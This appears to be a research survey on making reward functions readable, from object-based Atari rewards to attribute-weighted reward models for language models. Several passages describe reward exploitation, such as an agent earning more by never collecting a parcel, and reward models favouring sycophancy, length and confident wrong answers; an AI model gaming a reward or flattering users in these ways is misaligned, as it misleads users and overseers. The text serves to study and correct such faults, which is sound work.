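A reward for an Atari game is much easier to read if it refers to objects instead of pixels. In *OCALM*, Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a short description of a game and a list of its objects, with their positions, sizes and colours. The model first wrote functions for useful relationships, such as whether two objects had collided, then used them in a reward written as a Python program.

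In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road. The program adds 1 for reaching the top, adds a smaller amount for progress, and subtracts 1 for hitting a car, which is close to a list of weighted regions. The table compares agents trained on such programs with agents trained on the game's own score, averaged over three runs.

| Game | Written reward | Game's own score | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
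| Freeway | 32.4 | 33.8 | 0 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.5 | −20.7 |
| Seaquest | 672 | 1,132 | 68 |
| Skiing | −28,578 | −23,921 | −17,098 |

Agents trained on the written rewards did nearly as well in Freeway and Pong as agents trained on the game's own score. In Skiing, both kinds of agent did worse than random play, so that game provides little evidence about the written reward. When the researchers skipped the step about relationships, the Freeway agent scored 0 because the program failed to identify the player's chicken. A programmer can find such an error by reading the code.

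The object positions came from the game's internal data, which a robot in a kitchen does not have. *CoRe* (2026) points out that methods for writing rewards as code often need the environment's entire program. A vision system could supply the objects instead, but someone would then have to check that what it labels a chicken is always a chicken. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) reduces the manual work of defining features for readable policies by using models that handle both images and text.

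Kaufmann and colleagues did not use preference labels, and they acknowledge that the language model may choose poor relative sizes for the rewards. Human feedback could supply better sizes. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a robot has a linear reward that may lack an important feature. The user's spoken or written corrections help revise the list of features, and demonstrations set the features' weights. The list can therefore start short and grow when the user notices something missing.

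### Several small trees

A second remedy is to give each feature its own small reward and add the results:

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = f_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j(x_j)$$

Here $f_0$ is a constant and $f_j$ is a curve for feature $j$. Statisticians call this a *generalised additive model*. If each curve is a tree with four regions, ten features need 40 regions in total instead of over a million, and a reader can look at one curve at a time.

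*Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (2021) learns such a reward with curves built from soft decision trees. It uses expert demonstrations, so it doesn't show how well the method would work with preference labels.

A sum of curves, one for each feature, could represent all three oracle formulas for the flying tasks, including the ideal distance of 20 in Chase, because every term depends on a single feature. Bewley and colleagues compared their trees only with networks, so their results don't show how much of the gap between the two this form would close.

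A sum of curves cannot express a condition that links two features, such as penalising high speed only when a pedestrian is near. Adding a curve for every pair of features would solve this, but 30 features would require 435 additional curves.

### One reward for each stage

Hierarchy divides a task into successive stages. A delivery robot could have one reward for collecting a parcel and another for taking it to the depot. If a task has five stages with eight regions each, the reader still has 40 regions to check but never more than eight at once.

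*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes methods in which a language model writes a separate reward program for each subgoal. Saulières describes a 2019 approach that writes the reward as a *finite-state machine*, a diagram of stages and the events that lead from one to the next. Its learning algorithm uses the diagram to train agents efficiently. These methods show that agents can learn from rewards divided into parts, but not that a program could find the right stages from people's preferences.

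The reader also has to check the transitions between stages. If the robot earns 0.5 per step while collecting the parcel and 0.2 per step while delivering it, it can earn more by never picking the parcel up. Each stage's reward may look sensible on its own, so the reader has to compare returns for the whole task to find the fault.

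## Can rewards for language models be read in the same way?

A flight has an altitude and a speed, but an answer to a question has few measurable quantities that matter. A program can count the words, but it takes judgement to tell whether they are correct or honest. Readable rewards for language models therefore have two parts. A *scorer* gives the answer a number for each of several *attributes*, such as correctness or verbosity, and a *combiner* turns those numbers into a reward. The simplest combiner is a linear reward over the scores:

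$$r(x, y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt (the user's request), $y$ is the answer, $s_k$ is the score for attribute $k$, and $w_k$ is its weight. If correctness has a weight of 1 and verbosity a weight of −0.2, an answer that scores 3 for correctness and 4 for verbosity gets a reward of 2.2. The model usually gets this reward once, for the whole answer, so it cannot collect more by staying in a rewarded region, as an agent in a maze can.

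A person can read a short combiner in minutes, but the scorer is still a neural network, usually a language model with billions of adjustable numbers. In the flying tasks, a program computed the altitude exactly, whereas here the reader has to trust that the number labelled "correctness" measures correctness, much as a reader of an image-based reward has to trust the vision system.

### Decision trees over five ratings

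In January 2025, Li published a set of decision trees through RLHFlow, an open-source project on *reward models*, the usual name for learned reward functions for text. The trees use HelpSteer2, a collection of answers that people rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

Li first asked more than 30 language models which answer they preferred in each of 2,448 pairs. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and Li counted a preference only if the model chose the same answer both times. Thirteen models were consistent on fewer than half of the pairs, and five on fewer than 10%. Li excluded models that were consistent on fewer than 20%.

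Li then fitted one tree to each model's choices and one to people's. Each test uses the difference between the two answers' ratings, such as whether answer A is rated at least one point more helpful than answer B. Each leaf gives the share of its pairs in which the judge preferred A. A tree has at most three tests in a row, so it has no more than eight leaves.

The trees for people and for GPT-4o were nearly the same, with helpfulness at the top, correctness below it and coherence below that. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, had verbosity at the top. Among the other models, too, those that agreed least with people depended most on verbosity. The Llama result is more informative, because a tree with helpfulness at the top mostly shows that people prefer the answers they rate as better, given that HelpSteer2 defines helpfulness as the overall helpfulness of the answer.

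To turn this into a reward model that could score answers nobody had rated, Li retrained the last layer of an existing reward model to predict the five ratings, then fitted a new tree to the predictions. The table gives scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers.

| Base model | Original reward model | With predicted ratings and a tree |
|---|---|---|
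| Gemma-2-27B | 94.3 | 95.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 94.5 |

The tree therefore did not reduce accuracy on this test. Li did not test the tree and the retraining separately, so the improvement may come from the retraining instead of the tree.

The Gemma tree is harder to check than its small size suggests. Its first tests check whether a network's predicted helpfulness for the two answers differs by more than about 0.03 points, so the tree's result can depend on the second decimal place. People gave whole-number ratings, so nobody could confirm a difference that small.

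It also compares answers in pairs instead of giving each one a reward, and comparisons of this kind can go round in a circle. Suppose a tree picks the more helpful answer if the gap in helpfulness exceeds 0.03, and otherwise the more correct one:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 3.4 |
| B | 3.02 | 3.2 |
| C | 3.04 | 3.0 |

This tree prefers A to B and B to C, because the gap in helpfulness within each pair is too small to count, but it prefers C to A. Giving A, B and C one reward each could not reproduce these choices. A reward tree for flying avoids this problem because it assigns a number to each situation.

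### Choosing which attributes to label

HelpSteer2 came with ratings for every answer, but most preference data only records which answer was better. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, looked for a cheaper way to get attribute labels. A *concept bottleneck* is a network that compresses its input into a few named scores before producing an output. Their network had ten scores, including honesty, safety and readability.

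For each pair of answers and each attribute, a label records which answer is better on that attribute. Ten thousand pairs would need 100,000 such labels, so a program picks the most useful ones. It considers many plausible versions of the model, each of which gives a probability $p$ that answer A is better on the attribute, and computes the *expected information gain*:

$$\text{gain} = H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p)}$$

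$H$ is the uncertainty of a probability in bits, and the bars are averages over the versions. If one version gives 0.9 and another 0.1, the average is 0.5, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Each version's own probability has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. If both versions give 0.5, the gain is 0, because they make the same prediction and the label would not show which of them is right.

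In tests on UltraFeedback, a large collection of answers from 17 language models, this method improved the attribute scores faster than picking labels at random. Picking the labels with the highest predicted variance made little difference.

All the methods predicted overall preferences about equally well, even though their attribute scores differed in accuracy. A reward model can therefore pass the usual test on held-out preference labels while its attribute scores are poor. To find out whether each score measures the attribute it is named after, researchers have to test it separately. Here, GPT-4o supplied the attribute labels, so that test could only show whether a score such as "honesty" matched GPT-4o's judgment of honesty.

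### Weights that change with the prompt

In this model the weights depend on the prompt. ArmoRM, an earlier RLHFlow model, popularised this idea in 2024. It scores 19 attributes, and a small network sets their weights based on the prompt. Laguna and colleagues criticise ArmoRM for defining some attributes more than once, taking labels unevenly from different datasets, and never testing the attribute scores themselves.

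Letting the weights vary is useful because one fixed weight cannot suit every task. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of conciseness, which matters more in a summary than in a short story.

Fixed weights form a single list, which a person needs to read only once. If the weights change with the prompt, every prompt has its own list, and nobody can read the network that produces these lists. A reader who has seen the lists for 100 prompts still can't be certain what the list for the next prompt will be.

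Readers can also misread why the weights change. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask specialised questions and like detailed answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their choices may learn that medical questions call for jargon, when the preference comes from the experts. A patient who asks a medical question would then get an answer written for a doctor.

A similar test used two simulated groups, one judging answers by helpfulness and the other by harmlessness. When each group saw only its own type of prompt during training and the groups then swapped prompts, all three reward models ranked just under 55% of pairs correctly, which is little better than guessing. Mixing the prompts during training improved accuracy, as did discouraging the network from encoding which group a pair came from.

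A compromise would be to use one fixed list for each of a few types of prompt. A person could still read every list, but would also have to check how the program sorts prompts into types.

### A constitution with 329 attributes

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, went back to fixed weights but used far more attributes. They started from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which describes how the models should behave. A language model turned it into 329 attributes, each with a definition, a scale and notes for the scorer. The researchers revised the list so that a higher score always means more of one behaviour. For example, they replaced "political balance" with separate scores for left-wing and right-wing arguments, since an answer can make both or neither.

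Many attributes hardly varied in the experiments, so the fitted reward used only 89 attributes. A language model read the constitution and ranked several answers to each prompt. The weights were then chosen so that a linear formula reproduced these rankings as closely as possible.

The reward fitted to rankings by Gemma 3 12B had a positive weight on sycophancy, which was plainly wrong because the constitution tells models to avoid it. The same weight was near zero with rankings from a second model and negative with rankings from a third. If the reward had been a neural network, it would have had no weight labelled "sycophancy" to show this error.

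The researchers then added a penalty for sycophancy and trained models on the new reward. To measure the effect, they asked each model to rate a text from 1 to 5, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. The penalty made the two ratings much closer, even for types of text that were not in the training data.

Other weights also worked roughly as one would expect from their names. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the one on liberal arguments moved answers to the right, including on seven groups of political topics that the researchers had left out of training. Raising the weight on helpfulness made answers more helpful but also more harmful. The political weights had little effect on harmfulness, though rewarding helpfulness moved some models to the left.

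These tests give better evidence than reading a list, because they show what happens to a trained model when a weight changes. But they put only mild pressure on the reward, since the program picked the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set of candidates and the model learned to imitate that answer. Reinforcement learning would put more pressure on the reward, and Gaebler and colleagues leave open how well their reward would work then.

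A list of 89 weights is also a lot to read compared with a typical flight tree, which has only about 20 regions. The researchers found the sycophancy weight in an area they had set out to study, and nobody has tested how many people would notice it among the other 88.

### Four measured features and a hidden remainder

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, take the opposite approach and keep the neural network in the reward. They add four features that a program can measure or estimate: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it refuses the request, and how similar it is to the prompt. The reward is

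$$r = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + \boldsymbol{\phi}\cdot\mathbf{f} + \text{interactions}$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ contains the four features, $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ their weights, and $\mathbf{h}$ a long list of numbers that a network computes from the text. The interactions let the effect of a feature depend on the text.

The features helped the language models judge better. All ten models in the test scored below 0.74 without the features, and the best reached 0.84 with them, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

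The four weights are easy to read but are only part of the reward, because the network also takes the text as input and adds its own term. If the weight on length subtracts 0.5 points for every extra 100 words but the network's term rises by 0.8 points for the same words, the reward favours long answers even though its weight on length is negative. Oprea and Bâra use post hoc methods to find out what the network contributes, by estimating the effect of each feature and word. Their reward is more accurate than the text-only version, but it is not readable in the way a reward tree is.

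### Does a score measure what its name says?

The first version of the sycophancy attribute in the constitution project looked for signs such as praise. This was a poor measure because an answer may praise a poem that deserves it. Gaebler and colleagues therefore gave the scorer a tool that removes the user's opinion from the prompt and gets a new answer from the model. If the new answer reaches a different judgement, the original was sycophantic.

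This test matches the meaning of the word much better, but it takes a lot of resources, and only three of the 89 attributes use such a check. A language model scores the other 86 from the given answer, using worked examples. Even the improved sycophancy score was imprecise. Some sycophancy remained under the strongest penalties, partly because more sycophantic answers sometimes received lower scores.

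Attributes can also be hard to tell apart. In UltraFeedback, the scores for truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar made up a reward with a weight of 1/4 on truthfulness and 3/4 on instruction-following, and used it to label pairs of answers. They trained neural reward models on sets of pairs in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees. They then tested the models on new pairs, both with the same correlation as in training and with the correlation reversed, so that truthful answers tended to ignore the instructions.

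| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same relation | Accuracy, reversed relation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The left-hand results hardly change, so a test on similar data would not reveal the problem. This is causal confusion again, which affects weights as well as networks. Suppose the two weights are swapped, so that truthfulness gets 3/4 and instruction-following gets 1/4. If the two scores are normally distributed and uncorrelated, the swapped reward picks the same winner as the original in about 70% of pairs. With a correlation of 0.9, the figure rises to about 93%. When the scores are this correlated, the labels contain little evidence about which attribute matters more, although the fitted weights may look precise.

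### Length, confidence and flattery

An attribute score can also include something other than the attribute it is named after. Tests of ordinary reward models, which give a single score, show what to look for. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five such models, including one that led a standard ranking at the time.

The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer averaging about 171 words, and a wordier version of the correct answer averaging about 477. An unbiased reward model would pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was short or long. The oldest model picked the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, did so less often, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer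 to a long correct one.

All five models also preferred confident wrong answers to hesitant wrong ones. When a correct answer began by expressing doubt, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The researchers then added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each model could answer correctly, and the models favored that suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases.

Biases like these could seriously distort a readable reward. Suppose a helpfulness scorer adds 0.01 points for every 100 words. Padding an answer from 171 to 477 words would add about 0.031 points, enough to cross a threshold of 0.03 like the one in Li's Gemma tree. The tree's explanation would be that the longer answer won on helpfulness, with no mention of verbosity.

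Some of these biases are fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues take the list of numbers $\mathbf{h}$ inside the network for many long answers and many short ones, and compute the direction $\mathbf{p}$, of length 1, that separates the two averages. They then remove that direction:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

In the oldest model, this cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Across the five models, average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. A similar correction reduced the penalty for admitting doubt, but it did not work for flattery, because the models then also agreed less with users who were right. The researchers did not test the method on separate attribute scores.

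### The best and worst words

Nobody can list every bias in advance, so Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested every possible one-token answer to a question. A token is a word or a fragment of one. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. The vocabularies ranged from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens.

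Two models from the same developer scored words very differently. One ranked words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and words for violence and slurs at the bottom. The other scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that such words appear mostly in the rejected answers of the training data, and that the models therefore learned to penalise the words themselves.

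When the prompt asked for the "best" thing, all ten models gave higher scores to more common words. Positive words tend to be more common, and once this was accounted for, the effect remained clear in only two models. When the prompt asked for the "worst" thing, the effect remained clear in eight. The differences between models also depended partly on which language model each developer had started from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) follows this up with controlled training experiments.

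The ten models included ArmoRM and the network under Li's Gemma tree. Li retrained only that network's last layer, so it keeps most of what it had learned before. The experiment measured total rewards, so it doesn't show which attribute scores, if any, carry these biases. But a reader who looked only at the tree couldn't tell that the network underneath scores some words oddly.

The method is also limited because a researcher can learn little from a one-word answer about how a model judges a page of text. Still, of the methods discussed here, it comes closest to inspecting a whole reward instead of a sample of it.

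### What the attributes leave out

If an important attribute is missing from the list, its influence does not disappear. It moves to the attributes that resemble it. Take the reward with weights of 1/4 for truthfulness and 3/4 for instruction-following, and suppose the list includes only truthfulness. With equally spread scores and a correlation of 0.63, an ordinary linear fit would give truthfulness a weight of

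$$0.25 + 0.63 \times 0.75 \approx 0.72$$

A reader would conclude that people care about truthfulness nearly three times as much as they actually do. Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think it is implausible that anyone could list every attribute that matters.

One way to see how much a list leaves out is to write criteria that imitate an existing reward model, then count how often they fail to match its choices. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*. They trained a language model to write criteria in plain English, and a second language model used the criteria to choose between answers. Criteria scored higher when they led to the same choices as the reward model.

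For a reward model trained on the preferences of typical users, the best criteria matched the model's choice in about 76% of new pairs. A person who read only the criteria would therefore be wrong about what the model prefers in roughly one pair in four.

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes a similar method, which builds a short weighted list of objectives one at a time, each explaining what the earlier ones missed. The paper reports that such lists capture more than 90% of the behaviour of popular open-source reward models. This figure and the 76% come from different models and measures, so they don't show which method is better.

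The tree over five ratings seems to perform no worse on RewardBench, but this is weak evidence that the attributes are complete, because one of the five is overall helpfulness, which can reflect almost anything people like about an answer.

### Has anyone found a fault this way?

Researchers have found faults by reading such structures, but always in rewards they had built or chosen to study. The sycophancy weight is the clearest case, because the researchers saw it, corrected it and showed that trained models improved.

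The criteria from OpenAI also revealed preferences that a developer might not want. Those for typical users rewarded concrete results even if they contained small errors, and answers that accepted the user's assumptions. In a separate test on web pages, the criteria put appearance ahead of function, and the reward model preferred a page with broken buttons because its layout was better. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on such preferences could make a model flattering or confidently wrong. They did not test whether training a model on corrected criteria would help.

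*RewardExplainer* uses a program for most of the search. The program takes 50 pairs of answers and proposes reasons for the reward model's choices. It keeps a reason as a possible bias only if people preferred the answer the model rejected and if changing the relevant property, in both directions, changes the scores as predicted. These checks help rule out explanations that merely sound right, but they do not test whether a person could have found the bias by reading.

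Only Gaebler and colleagues planted a fault to see whether it would spread. They changed preference labels on job recommendations so that a growing share matched gender stereotypes. Models trained with neural rewards picked up the bias, while models trained with the 89-attribute reward hardly changed. One of the 89 attributes measures whether a model treats men and women differently, but none measures which of them benefits, so that reward had no direct way to favor stereotypes.

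The comparison somewhat favours the readable reward, because its fit also included unaltered rankings from three other tasks, while the neural rewards learned only from the altered job labels at this stage. The researchers also did not ask anyone to find the fault. If some of the bias had entered through related attributes, a reader would have had to recognise it in weights whose names do not mention gender.

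None of these studies includes a blind check, but one could be done using the attributes, fitted weights and 445 sets of trained model adjustments that Gaebler and colleagues have published.
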